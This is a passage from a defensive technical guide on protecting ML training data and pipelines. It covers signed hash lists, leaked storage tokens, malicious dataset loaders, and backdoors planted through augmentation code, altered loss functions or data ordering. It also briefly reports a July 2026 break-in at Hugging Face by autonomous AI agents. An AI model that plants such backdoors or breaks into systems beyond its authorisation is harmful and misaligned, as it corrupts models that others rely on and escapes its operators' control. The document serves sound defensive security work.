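3. If the method weighs all 25 pixels in each block equally, the result is a mixture of greys with a standard deviation of about 26. If it copies one pixel from each block, the result is still pure black and white, with a standard deviation of about 128.

A figure well above 26 means a few pixels have too much influence. The client should replace that step with area resizing and remake the small copies from the original files, since copies made with the old method may contain hidden pictures.

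Before discarding the old method, the client can use it to look for attacks. The client shrinks each original twice, once with the old method and once with area resizing, and compares the results in small patches. Clean pictures with fine textures will also differ a little, so a reviewer should start with the largest differences. Quiring, Müller and Rieck found about half of the hidden triggers with a similar comparison, which also flagged 1.7% of clean pictures.

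Finally, reviewers should compare a sample of images from the last resizing step with the originals. They should check each label against the resized image, because the model will learn from that version.

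## Protecting training data in storage and in transit

After reviewers approve a dataset, the client may keep it for months and train on it many times. If somebody changes the files during that time, the model trains on material that no reviewer has seen. An attacker who can write to the client's storage can change pictures, captions and labels, and can add or delete files. Some backdoors need only a few hundred documents, so a few minutes of access could be enough to plant one.

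### How clean files can change

Cloud storage services usually control access with credentials such as passwords or access tokens. A token is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request, and anyone who has a copy can do whatever it permits. Attackers find tokens in published code or steal them from infected computers. They don't need one if the owner has accidentally let anyone change the stored files. An attacker who takes over a machine that processes the data can use that machine's permissions, and an employee may already have permission to edit the files.

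If the client downloads a dataset over an unencrypted connection, anyone who controls a network device along the route can replace the contents. TLS, the encryption used for "https" addresses, prevents this by having the client's computer check the server's identity and reject data altered on the way. But TLS doesn't help if somebody altered the file on the server before the download began.

Saved copies are another weak point. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who replaces a file on a mirror site or in a cache, the folder where software keeps earlier downloads. Software often reuses a cached file without contacting the source again, so it could keep loading the altered file even though the original is clean. The study concerns code that comes with models, but a cached dataset has the same weakness.

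### A storage link that was valid until 2051

In June 2023, researchers at the security company Wiz found a link that gave unusually broad access in a public code repository run by Microsoft's AI research division. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets the owner of a storage account on Microsoft's Azure cloud share files without giving out a password. The owner chooses which files the token covers, what its holder can do with them and when it expires.

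Microsoft researchers shared image-recognition models through a link containing an access token that covered the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. Anyone with the link could read, overwrite or delete files in the account. The token was due to expire in October 2051.

The repository had included a link with an SAS token since July 2020. The researchers extended the token's expiry date in October 2021, and Microsoft cancelled it two days after Wiz reported it. Because an SAS token's permissions are part of the signed link, outsiders could overwrite the files for at least 20 months.

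Neither company reports that anybody did. Microsoft (2023) investigated and concluded that the exposure had put no customers at risk, but its report deals with the private information in the storage account and doesn't mention comparing the shared models with earlier copies. Azure's records might not have been enough to tell either. Wiz explains that Azure doesn't log the creation of such tokens, that owners have to turn on detailed usage logs for each account, and that the default records go back only 93 days.

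It's also unclear whether the account held any public datasets. Wiz describes the shared files as open-source training data, but the repository's instructions were for downloading models.

Microsoft could have fixed the exposure sooner. Its scanner had flagged the link, but the company wrongly dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

### Access tokens in public code

An exposure reported later that year definitely included datasets. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how Lanyado's team at Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face access tokens. The team found 1,681 that still worked, and 655 of them had write permission. Some of the tokens gave the researchers write access to 14 datasets, each downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. To demonstrate the access, they created a model repository called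 "test" in the account where Meta publishes its Llama models.

The researchers informed the owners, and many of the organisations revoked their tokens the same day. Lanyado describes what an attacker could have done with the datasets but reports no case of anyone altering one. Others could have run the same search earlier, so someone may still have altered a dataset. Hugging Face stores datasets in Git, which keeps a history of changes, so owners can check for edits that nobody on their team made.

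Lanyado advised Hugging Face to scan continuously for exposed tokens. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the platform now scans for accidentally leaked credentials.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026). The intrusion began with a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines when the company's software processed it.

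Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that anybody had tampered with public models or datasets. The disclosure doesn't state whether the intruder changed any of the internal datasets.

Hugging Face later published a longer report. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company found no unauthorised changes to the software it distributes and no sign that the machines it examined had written to its database. Dubach cautions that these findings have limits. For example, finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruder lacked the access to publish one.

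None of this suggests that clients trained on altered public data. But a client that had recorded hashes of a dataset before July could download the same version again and compare the hashes, rather than rely on the company's investigation.

### Datasets that run code when opened

Some datasets come in formats that standard software can't read. Hugging Face's datasets library, a widely used program for downloading and opening datasets, used to handle these with loading scripts, small Python programs that publishers could upload along with their data. The library would run the script on the computer of anyone who opened the dataset. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) note in *Models Are Codes* that it did this by default.

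A loading script has the same permissions as the person who runs it. It can read that person's access tokens and overwrite any dataset they can edit. A client can therefore end up with a poisoned copy of a carefully checked dataset because somebody opened an unrelated one on the same machine.

Zhao and colleagues found such loading scripts in 6,578 of the 176,386 datasets (3.7%) in a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Their scanner looked for risky operations, such as running system commands or opening network connections, then traced how data moved through the program and compared the result with known malicious patterns. In just over three months it found nine malicious scripts, about one in 730, and 91 malicious models.

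The malicious files did things like steal passwords from browsers, collect information about the machine or give an attacker remote control of it. The researchers don't list altered training data among the effects, but an attacker with remote control can edit any training data the machine can edit.

Hugging Face has since restricted loading scripts. It turned off the website's preview for datasets with these scripts because people were abusing it, according to a staff reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. In mid-2025, version 4.0.0 of the library removed support for the scripts, and trying to open a dataset that uses one now produces an error.

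The change stopped some old datasets from loading. In the thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user couldn't load a standard dataset for training software to find names in text. Replies suggested using a copy without a script or going back to an older version of the library. *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a thread from July 2025, also recommends a version below 4.0.0.

Going back to an old version restores the risk for every dataset the client opens with it. It also leaves the client with outdated software, since the library had reached version 5.2.0 by November 2026. A client who needs a dataset with a script can convert it once on an isolated machine that has no credentials and no access to other data, save the result in a plain format such as CSV or Parquet, and delete the machine. Using somebody else's converted copy is easier, but then the client has to trust whoever made it.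 The copy suggested in the Conll2003 thread was in the account of one of the library's developers, which is about as trustworthy a source as a client can find for such a copy.

Hugging Face's own systems still had a similar weakness a year later. The July 2026 intruder abused a dataset loader that ran remote code, among other features. The company has now fixed this weakness.

Recent studies have focused on models that run code when loaded. Digregorio and colleagues examined settings and file formats that developers promote as safe, and found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run an attacker's code. They conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. They found that people widely rely on unsafe default settings and are often confused about what running remote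 code means.

These results matter for datasets because clients often use downloaded models to filter or label their data. A malicious filter model could change the files it is supposed to check. The filtering job should have read-only access to the original files and write its results somewhere else.

### A tampering example

Suppose a client stores pictures of road signs along with a file called labels.csv, which gives the type of sign in each picture. One line labels picture 412 as a stop sign. When the file arrives, the client computes its SHA-256 hash, which is usually written as 64 characters but is shortened here to 9f3a.

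Months later, an attacker with a leaked token changes "stop sign" to "speed limit", which changes the file's hash to 41c7. Before the next training run, the client hashes the file again and compares the result with the recorded hash. The table shows what happens if the client stored the original hash in the same folder as the data or in a signed list that the attacker can't edit.

| What happened | Hash of the file now | Hash kept beside the file | Hash in the signed list | Outcome |
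|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed anything | 9f3a | 9f3a | 9f3a | Both checks pass |
| The attacker changed the label | 41c7 | 9f3a | 9f3a | Both checks raise an alarm |
| The attacker changed the label and the hash beside the file | 41c7 | 41c7 | 9f3a | Only the signed list raises an alarm |
| Somebody changed the label before the client received the file | 41c7 | 41c7 | 41c7 | Both checks pass |

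In the third row, the attacker easily defeats the hash beside the file, because anyone can compute a hash and the token that lets the attacker overwrite the labels also works on the recorded hash. A hash in the same folder is still useful for noticing a failing disk or an incomplete download.

The signed list works because making a signature requires a secret. If L is the list of files and hashes, the client computes

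s = Sign(k, H(L))

where H is the hash function and k is a private key. Anyone can check the signature s with the matching public key, but only somebody who has k can make a valid one. If the attacker puts 41c7 in the list, H(L) changes and the old signature no longer matches. If the client stores k in the same account as the data, however, the attacker can simply sign the new list.

The last row shows why hashes can't replace inspection. The client hashed a file that was already poisoned, so the file always matches its hash.

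### Protecting a stored dataset

A client can set up this protection with ordinary tools.

1. **Hash the files on arrival.** Download them over TLS, compare them with the publisher's hashes if there are any, and compute the client's own hashes before other software opens or converts the files.
2. **Write a list of the files.** Include each file's name, size and hash, and give the list a version number.
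3. **Sign the list with separate credentials.** The account that signs should not be able to write to the data, and the accounts that write to the data should not have the signing key.
4. **Lock the storage.** Turn on versioning, so that overwriting a file creates a new version and keeps the old one. Then remove write permission from every account that only needs to read.
5. **Verify before each run.** On the training machines, check the signature and the version number, look for missing or extra files, and hash every file again. If anything differs, stop the run and keep the altered file for investigators.

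The list has to include file names because an attacker can also poison a dataset by adding files, or skew it by deleting some. The version number lets the training job detect when an attacker has restored an old version. For example, if the client finds poison in version 3 and replaces it with version 4, an attacker could put back the version 3 files together with their old list, whose signature is genuine. The training job should therefore get the expected version number and the public key from its own protected settings instead of from the storage account.

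Versioning alone doesn't stop an attacker with full control, which anyone with the Microsoft link had, because the attacker may be able to delete the old versions too. Many storage services offer a retention lock that prevents deletion until a set date. Otherwise, the client can keep a second copy in an account with different administrators.

Verifying the files after they arrive on the training machines also detects changes made in transit and in caches. It can't detect changes made between the check and the moment the model receives the data.

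The client can reduce the damage from a leaked token by limiting what the token allows. Microsoft recommends SAS tokens that cover as few files as possible, permit only the necessary operations and expire within an hour. A training run that lasts for weeks would have to keep requesting new tokens. Wiz recommends keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account. It also advises against sharing files with the type of token in the Microsoft case, because the owner can cancel such a token only by replacing the key that signed it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key.

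A software "fingerprint" does not always verify a file's integrity. Hugging Face's datasets library, for example, uses fingerprints to decide whether it can reuse a cached dataset. In a July 2026 proposal, found in a copy of the library's issue records on Hugging Face, a contributor points out that these fingerprints depend on details the server reports, such as a file's modification time. If the server doesn't update those details, the fingerprint stays the same even though the file has changed.

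### What verification costs

Most of the work in verification is reading all the data. A machine that reads and hashes one gigabyte per second would take about five days to check CommonPool's 450 terabytes of images, but 100 such machines working in parallel would take 75 minutes.

The list can also become large. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a separate hash for each of CommonPool's 12.8 billion images would need about 410 gigabytes. If the client packs the images into archives of 10,000 and hashes the archives, the hashes need only about 41 megabytes. But a mismatch then shows only that something in an archive has changed, and the client needs a clean copy to find out which image it was.

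Checking a random sample of the archives would be cheaper but is easy to defeat. If an attacker has altered k archives and the client checks a share f of them, the chance of missing every altered archive is roughly

(1 − f)^k

If 250 poisoned documents are spread across 250 different archives, checking a 1% sample of the archives misses them all only about 8% of the time. That is much better than asking people to read a sample of documents. But an attacker who can write to the storage can put all 250 documents in a single archive, which the same check has a 99% chance of missing. A client worried about deliberate tampering therefore has to check every archive.

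### Keeping a record of where the data came from

Datasets also change for good reasons. The client removes duplicates, corrects labels, shrinks images and deletes files at their owners' request. Each change produces new hashes, so somebody has to sign a new list, and an insider could slip a poisoned file in among hundreds of legitimate edits.

A provenance record makes such changes traceable. For each file, it lists the source, the date of collection, the person or program that made each change, and the hashes before and after. When the client finds a poisoned sample, it can look up everything else that came from the same source or employee.

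The record needs protection too, since an attacker might rewrite it to hide a change. A common method is to chain the entries together:

eₙ = H(eₙ₋₁, cₙ)

Here cₙ describes the nth change and eₙ₋₁ is the hash from the previous entry. Editing the description of change 40 alters e₄₀, which alters e₄₁ and every later value. As with a hash stored beside its file, an attacker who can edit the whole record could recalculate all these values, so the client has to keep a signed copy of the latest one somewhere else.

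For files made by a script, the client can also record the hashes of the original file and the script. If the script always gives the same result for the same input, an auditor can run it again on a few originals and compare the hashes. This check would reveal a resized picture that somebody had replaced before the client signed the list. It doesn't work for steps that involve chance unless the client also saves the random settings.

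An insider with permission to sign changes can still approve poisoned data. Requiring a second person to review and sign each change makes this harder, though the reviewer may not recognise a well-made poisoned sample.

### What official guidance recommends

Government agencies recommend much the same measures. On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI released non-binding joint guidance with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the guidance.

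*AI Data Security* (2025), from the NSA and other agencies, recommends using hashes to detect changes in storage and in transit. It also recommends digitally signing each dataset when it arrives and having whoever revises the data later sign the revision. The data should be kept in an append-only record, where people can add entries but can't change existing ones, so that no single party can alter the data without leaving a trace. If the client saves a resized or cropped version of a picture, it should store that version as a new entry and document the change.

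The agencies say that these measures don't make a poisoned dataset safe. They advise clients to check data for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and to protect it afterwards from insiders and outside attackers.

Some of their advice does less against poisoning than it might seem. They recommend encrypting stored data, which mainly keeps it secret. A storage service normally decrypts files for any account with permission and accepts that account's changes, so a stolen token with write permission usually works just as well on encrypted storage. They also recommend signatures that future quantum computers couldn't forge. These make sense for records that must last for decades, but a token exposed in public code is a more immediate danger for most clients.

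NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), published two months before the joint guidance, catalogues attacks and mitigations and helps a client work out what it is defending against. The joint guidance is closer to a checklist for the people who run the storage. Both cover integrity. The security company Venafi, summarising an earlier edition of the NIST catalogue, lists provenance and integrity attestation among the mitigations for poisoning, alongside cleaning the training data and clustering it to find unusual samples.

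A signed list of hashes doesn't make the model less accurate, and an attacker can't get around it by designing better poisoned data. The attacker has to steal the signing key, tamper with the program that checks the hashes, or poison the data before the client signs the list. This gives hashes and signatures an advantage over most catalogued defences. NIST describes how researchers repeatedly proposed defences against evasion attacks, only for stronger attacks to defeat them, and some defences that do hold up reduce the model's accuracy.

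The agencies suggest requiring a formal certificate that data from other organisations contains nothing known to be compromised. A supplier could honestly sign such a certificate for a dataset with poison that nobody has found yet, so the client should also ask for the supplier's provenance record and signed list of hashes. If someone later discovers that a source was poisoned, the client can use the record and hashes to check whether it trained on any of the affected files.

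## Checking how data are augmented, ordered and loaded

A signed list of hashes lets the client confirm that the files on the training machines are the ones it approved. But software turns those files into batches before the model trains on them, and an attacker who controls that software can change what the model learns while every hash still matches.

The data loader picks the samples for each batch, usually in a random order that it redraws every epoch (one pass through the dataset). After the augmentation code alters the samples, the loader sends the batch to the training program.

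The software holds the augmented pictures only in memory and discards them after use. ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures take up about 193 gigabytes as uncompressed 224×224 colour images, so saving a new set in each of 90 epochs would take about 17 terabytes. Few clients would pay to store that much, so the changes that Intel's researchers call transient usually leave nothing for an investigator to examine.

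### Augmentation code that plants a backdoor

Many clients use augmentation code that somebody else wrote. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built three malicious versions of such code, none of which needs a poisoned dataset or access to the client's model.

The simplest version rotates some of the pictures by 45 degrees and changes their labels to a class the attacker chose. Rotation is a normal augmentation, so the pictures look harmless. The attacker later triggers the backdoor by rotating an input. On CIFAR-10, the trained model put every rotated test picture in the attacker's class, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% without the attack. Blurring and inverting the colours worked about as well. A user could also trigger the backdoor accidentally by submitting a tilted photograph.

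A client can catch the rotation attack by comparing each label before and after augmentation. That check is less useful for methods that are meant to change labels, such as CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels. When the researchers used CutMix as the trigger, the backdoor worked on more than 99% of CIFAR-10 test pictures.

Another version uses a neural network that generates new training pictures from existing ones. Rance and colleagues trained the generator to turn some handwritten 1s into 0s with a trigger pattern. The loader keeps the original label, so the classifier learns to read a 0 with the pattern as a 1. Reading the code wouldn't reveal the attack, because it is in the generator's parameters. In the most successful test on MNIST, the backdoor worked 99.7% of the time, but accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.3% to 83.3%, which any client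 would notice.

The most sophisticated version modifies AugMix, a method that blends several randomly altered copies of a picture. The malicious code chooses the supposedly random blending weights so that the batch's gradient resembles that of a batch with triggers and false labels. This is gradient matching applied to the augmentation's settings instead of individual pixels. Because the code has no access to the client's model, it trains a surrogate at the same time. After ten normal epochs, ten of these batches were enough to make a CIFAR-10 model assign 95.8% of triggered pictures to the attacker's class. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 83.8% to 79.1%.

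Every picture in those ten batches is correctly labelled and could have come from the genuine AugMix, so inspecting the pictures wouldn't help. Reading the code would, because it has to contain a surrogate model and a search for the right weights. The search also takes a noticeable amount of time.

A client can block some of these attacks by limiting what the augmentation code receives and stores. The rotation attack has to change labels, and the AugMix attack has to store information between calls. Both are easy in popular frameworks, where augmentation code often wraps the whole dataset. If the client instead passes the code one picture at a time, without its label, and doesn't let it store anything, the generator attack still works, but the other two don't work as the researchers built them.

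### Code that alters the loss

An attacker can also change how the training program scores the model's answers, without altering the batches. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, hid an attack in the code that computes the loss. They call it blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model.

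For each batch, the code computes the normal loss ℓ. It then makes copies of the samples, adds a trigger and the attacker's label, and computes a second loss ℓ* on the copies. The training program receives

ℓ_total = a · ℓ + b · ℓ*

where a and b are weights that add up to 1. If b is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its real job. The attacker can't tune the weights by trial and error, so the code works them out during training. It computes the gradient of each loss and picks the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible, which stops either task from overwhelming the other.

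The backdoors barely reduced accuracy. An ImageNet model trained from scratch was 65.3% accurate with or without the attack, but the attacked model labelled 99% of pictures containing a nine-pixel pattern as hens. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a language model to judge whether film reviews were positive. With the altered code, the model rated 98% of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive. Anybody who mentions him in a review triggers this backdoor, so the attacker doesn't have to submit anything. A third model counted the faces in a photograph, but when one pixel was switched off, it identified four particular people instead, with 62% accuracy.

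*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) classifies this kind of attack as model poisoning because it changes the training procedure. The effect on the model is much the same as adding triggered samples to the dataset, but the client cannot detect the attack by inspecting the dataset.

The client has to test the code instead. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that three popular code repositories had tests that checked only the shape of the loss, such as whether it was a single number, and not its value. A client can write a short, independent version of the loss function and compare its output with the original's on a few fixed batches. A test run only before training could miss the attack, because the malicious code in the ImageNet experiment did nothing until the loss had fallen below 2. The client should therefore repeat the comparison on copies of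 the model saved late in training.

Slow training is a less reliable warning. The attack adds computation to each batch it alters, but the researchers reduced the overhead by attacking only 10% of the batches. Training time and memory use also vary a lot with hardware and batch size, so a client would need a stable baseline to notice the difference.

The same access lets an attacker steal data. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) wrote training code that hid private data in a model without noticeably reducing its accuracy. In one test, an attacker who obtained the finished text classifier could recover 70% of its 10,000 training documents. In another, code that looked like augmentation added artificial pictures whose labels encoded real ones. The researchers reconstructed 17 complete faces by querying the finished model.

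### Why order matters

Some attacks leave the samples, labels and loss function unchanged and alter only the order in which the model receives the data. This can work because each update starts from the parameters the previous update produced.

Two batches and a single parameter θ are enough to show the effect. Suppose batch A has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and batch B has the loss 1.5(θ + 1)², so their gradients are θ − 1 and 3(θ + 1). Training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1.

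| Order | θ after the first batch | θ after the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.10 | 0.10 − 0.1 × 3.3 = −0.23 |
| B, then A | 0 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.30 | −0.30 − 0.1 × (−1.3) = −0.17 |

The model has trained on the same data in both cases but ends up with different parameters. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, use a general formula for an epoch of N batches. With α as the step size, it is

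θ_end ≈ θ₀ − α · Σⱼ gⱼ + α² · Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ Hⱼ gₖ

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting parameters θ₀, and Hⱼ is the batch's curvature, or how quickly that gradient changes as the parameters change. The first sum is the same for any order of the batches. In the double sum, each batch's curvature multiplies only the gradients of earlier batches, so its value depends on the order.

In the example, the first sum moves θ to −0.2 in either order. The curvatures are 1 for A and 3 for B. The second-order term is 0.01 × 3 × (−1) = −0.03 if A comes first and 0.01 × 1 × 3 = 0.03 if B comes first. Adding each of these to −0.2 gives the two results in the table.

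The gap between the two orders shrinks with the square of the step size, so reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the gap from 0.06 to 0.0006. But an attacker can repeat the same order in every epoch. With a step size of 0.1, θ then settles at about −0.62 if A always comes first and at −0.46 if B always does, while the total loss is lowest at −0.5. Drawing a new random order for each epoch lets such errors partly cancel.

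### Attacks that only change the order

Shumailov and colleagues assume that the attacker controls whatever decides which samples arrive next, which could be the sampling code, the storage system, the operating system or the disk. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker can't see the client's model and knows nothing about the data in advance.

During the first epoch, the malicious code passes on every batch unchanged while recording the data and training a surrogate model on them. From the second epoch, it ranks the data by the surrogate's loss and delivers them in a harmful order, such as from lowest loss to highest. The attacker uses the loss as a substitute for the second-order term, which takes much more computation to calculate directly. The substitution is reasonable because badly wrong answers tend to produce large gradients.

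The attacker can reorder whole batches or reshuffle individual samples between batches. Reordering has less effect because a random batch contains both easy and hard samples, so the batches are fairly similar. Reshuffling can put the easiest samples in one batch and the hardest in another.

The table shows test accuracy in per cent with batches of 32. Each range covers four ways of sorting the data. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and AG News contains news articles classified by topic.

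| Dataset | No attack | Batches reordered | Samples reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 78.2 to 79.7 | 26.1 to 31.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 51.5 to 54.0 | 18.0 to 31.4 |
| AG News | 90.9 | 90.4 to 91.8 | 56.5 to 89.2 |

The table understates the damage from reshuffling because the researchers report each model at its best epoch. For reshuffling, that was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only watching. The 26% accuracy for CIFAR-10 therefore comes from a model that had only just begun normal training. Once the attack started, the image models did little better than random guessing, which makes the attack easy to notice.

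The reordering figures probably overstate the effect of order. The attacker replayed the batches recorded in the first epoch, including their random crops and rotations, so the model never received freshly augmented pictures. These models scored more than 99% on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, which suggests they had memorised them. When the loader drew new batches in every epoch and the attacker could only rearrange those, CIFAR-10 accuracy was between 89.4% and 90.3%, almost the same as without an attack. Reshuffling still reduced accuracy to between 10.6% and 35.2% under these conditions.

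Results on text were weaker and less consistent. Reordering batches made no real difference on AG News, and one way of reshuffling lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. All these figures come from single runs, and the researchers put the standard deviation at up to 3% for images and about 15% for text.

An attacker can waste the client's money by reordering the training data for just one epoch. Shumailov and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model in its tenth epoch and then let training continue normally. The most damaging order, in which each batch contained only one class, wiped out most of the model's earlier progress. Even reordering whole batches from low loss to high left the model three percentage points behind at epoch 100.

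### Backdoors made from natural samples

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors without adding a trigger to any training picture. The code builds a batch with triggers and false labels and computes its gradient, but never trains the client's model on it. The code then draws 300 random batches of real, correctly labelled pictures and delivers the one whose gradient is closest to the poisoned batch's. Training on the delivered batch changes the model's parameters roughly as the poisoned batch would have.

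The researchers tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier after ten normal epochs. Most models learned the backdoor within three to five of these batches. With access to the client's model, the best success rate was 91% ± 13. With only a surrogate, it was 68% ± 19. The ± values are standard deviations across target classes, so some classes were much easier to attack than others. Poisoning the pictures directly worked more than 99% of the time.

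Both results depend on a conspicuous trigger, a flag-like pattern over the whole picture. When the trigger was white lines across the top of the picture, the success rate was at most 34% if the attacker had access to the model and 18% if not. An unattacked model also put about 10% of such pictures in the target class. A text classifier reacted to a string of 50 commas 69% of the time when trained with batches of 32, but 5% of the time with batches of 128.

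This backdoor requires the attacker to repeat some samples and leave out others, so a client could detect it by counting how often the model received each sample. This count wouldn't reveal reordering or reshuffling.

### Whether this carries over to large models

Developers of large language models often train on each document only once. The attack in its original form can't work in that case, because the attacker spends the first epoch watching and there is no second epoch to attack. An attacker who controlled the storage system could read and rank the documents in advance, but none of the studies discussed here tried this.

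It is also unclear how well these attacks work with large batches. The text backdoor almost disappeared at 128 samples per batch, and the open Pythia models were trained with batches of 1,024 sequences. But Shumailov and colleagues argue that a larger dataset gives the attacker more natural samples to choose from, and the AugMix backdoor worked best with the largest batches tested.

The order of training data affects what a model learns in a single pass. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) estimated how much a finished model would change if one sample had been missing from the step that used it. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the estimated effect was large for a very short time at the start of training and much smaller for a long stretch in the middle, then grew towards the end. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data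 Attribution* (2025) also reports that the effect of removing a sample depends on when it is removed.

The rise towards the end occurs because each update can reduce the effect of earlier ones, while the last batch keeps its full effect. In the two-batch example, batch A moves θ by 0.10, but the update for batch B then reduces that shift to 0.07.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this with one-billion-parameter language models trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers inserted texts such as biographies and book passages during different quarters of training. Models that received the texts only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end. Models that received them only in the last quarter remembered them better than models that received them throughout. The researchers recommend putting sensitive data early in training. A client might do the same with its least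 trusted sources, although a model that forgets a biography may still retain a backdoor.

Backdoors seem to fade more slowly. At the same step size, four fully poisoned batches were enough to plant the German backdoor in Pythia whether Souly and colleagues started from a checkpoint about a quarter of the way through training, halfway or near the end, so the amount of earlier clean data made no difference. When they continued training from the last checkpoint on clean data, the backdoor weakened only gradually.

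In fine-tuning, the attack worked best when the poisoned samples were spread evenly. Putting 100 or more at the end also worked, but not when the step size shrank towards zero over the run, as it does under many training schedules. An attacker who can add poisoned samples therefore gains little by controlling the order, because the client's random shuffling already spreads them out. Zhang and colleagues placed their poisoned documents at random and assumed the attacker had no control over the order.

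Controlling the order of training data would matter more to an attacker who can't add data. The available evidence on large models comes from researchers who were trying to improve training. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that language models did better when the same selected texts were ordered from easy to hard than when they were ordered randomly. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orderings based on linguistic difficulty. The order affected training stability in smaller Pythia models, but the differences narrowed as the models grew. This is mildly reassuring, but sorting by difficulty also grouped the texts by source, and neither team was looking for the most harmful order.

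The latest deliberate attack had only a small effect. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures and placed them first in the training order, aiming to make parts of the network output zero and stop learning. Accuracy after five epochs fell from 95.93% to 95.04%, even though the attacker had full access to the model. Each result comes from one run, and moving 50 pictures did less harm than moving 20, so chance may account for some of the difference. When the researchers added 200 artificial pictures to a dataset that the client shuffled, accuracy fell to between 86% and 88% in most tests.

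For a client training a large language model, then, added samples and tampered code are more urgent concerns than an attacker reordering the data. But checking the order takes little effort, and the records used to check it also help detect other kinds of tampering.

### Making a training run checkable

The client needs to decide in advance what each batch should contain and then record what the model received.

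1. **Pin the code.** Record the exact version and hash of the loader, the augmentation code, the loss function and every library they use. Include the parameters of any network that generates or alters samples. Sign this list and install only what is on it.
2. **Commit to a random seed.** The seed is the number from which software calculates its random choices. Fix it after freezing the dataset and before training starts.
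3. **Log every batch.** Record the step number, the identifier of each sample and a hash of the finished batch.
4. **Compare the log with the expected order.** Anybody who has the seed and the list of files can recalculate which samples belonged in each batch.
5. **Replay selected batches.** On a separate machine, rebuild them from the verified files and compare the hashes.

The seed needs protection because somebody who can choose it freely could try a million seeds and keep the one with the most harmful order. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where their randomness came from. One way is for two employees each to pick a secret random number, a and b, and record its hash before either reveals the number. The client then computes

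s = H(a, b, H(L))

where L is the signed list of files and H is a cryptographic hash function. Neither employee can steer the seed s alone. Including L ties the seed to one version of the dataset.

The client should also calculate the random settings for each picture separately, from the seed, the epoch and the picture's identifier. An auditor can then recreate one crop or rotation without repeating everything that came before it. This also exposes the AugMix attack, because blending weights chosen by the attacker won't match the ones calculated from the seed.

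The log is small compared with the pictures themselves, which would take 17 terabytes to save for 90 epochs of ImageNet. Identifiers of eight bytes each take up about 0.9 gigabytes, and SHA-256 hashes of batches of 256 pictures add about 14 megabytes. Because a compromised loader could report one batch and deliver another, the training program should compute the hashes itself and send them to append-only storage.

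A client without a committed seed can still use the log to check that each sample appears exactly once per epoch and that the mix of classes in each batch looks random. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, the chance that a random batch of 32 contains only one class is about 1 in 10³¹.

Replaying a few batches at random can easily miss a short attack. The AugMix backdoor took only ten batches, and an auditor who replays 1% of all batches has about a 90% chance of missing all ten. But preparing batches doesn't involve running the model, so rebuilding all of them takes far less computation than training again. A client with a lot at stake can rebuild every batch and replay only some of the training steps.

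To replay a training step, the auditor loads a saved checkpoint, supplies the logged batches and compares the resulting parameters with those in the next checkpoint. The replay exposes the attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov if it uses an independent version of the loss function. The parameters may not match exactly, because graphics processors can give slightly different results from one run to the next. The auditor has to allow for small differences, so a subtle attack might go undetected.

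This kind of replay is practical for language models if the developer has kept the right records. Souly and colleagues could resume Pythia's training under nearly the original conditions because its developers had published code, checkpoints and the internal state of the optimiser, the program that applies the updates. Wei and colleagues kept the order of their training data fixed and released TokenSmith, a tool for inspecting and editing such datasets.

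The table shows what each check can find. It assumes that the auditor's copy of the code is the same as the approved one.

| Tampering | Comparing the order | Rebuilding batches | Replaying steps with an independent loss function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches reordered or samples reshuffled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Samples repeated or left out | Yes | Yes | No |
| Augmentation code changed after approval | No | Yes | No |
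| Augmentation code malicious when approved | No | No | No |
| Loss function altered | No | No | Yes |

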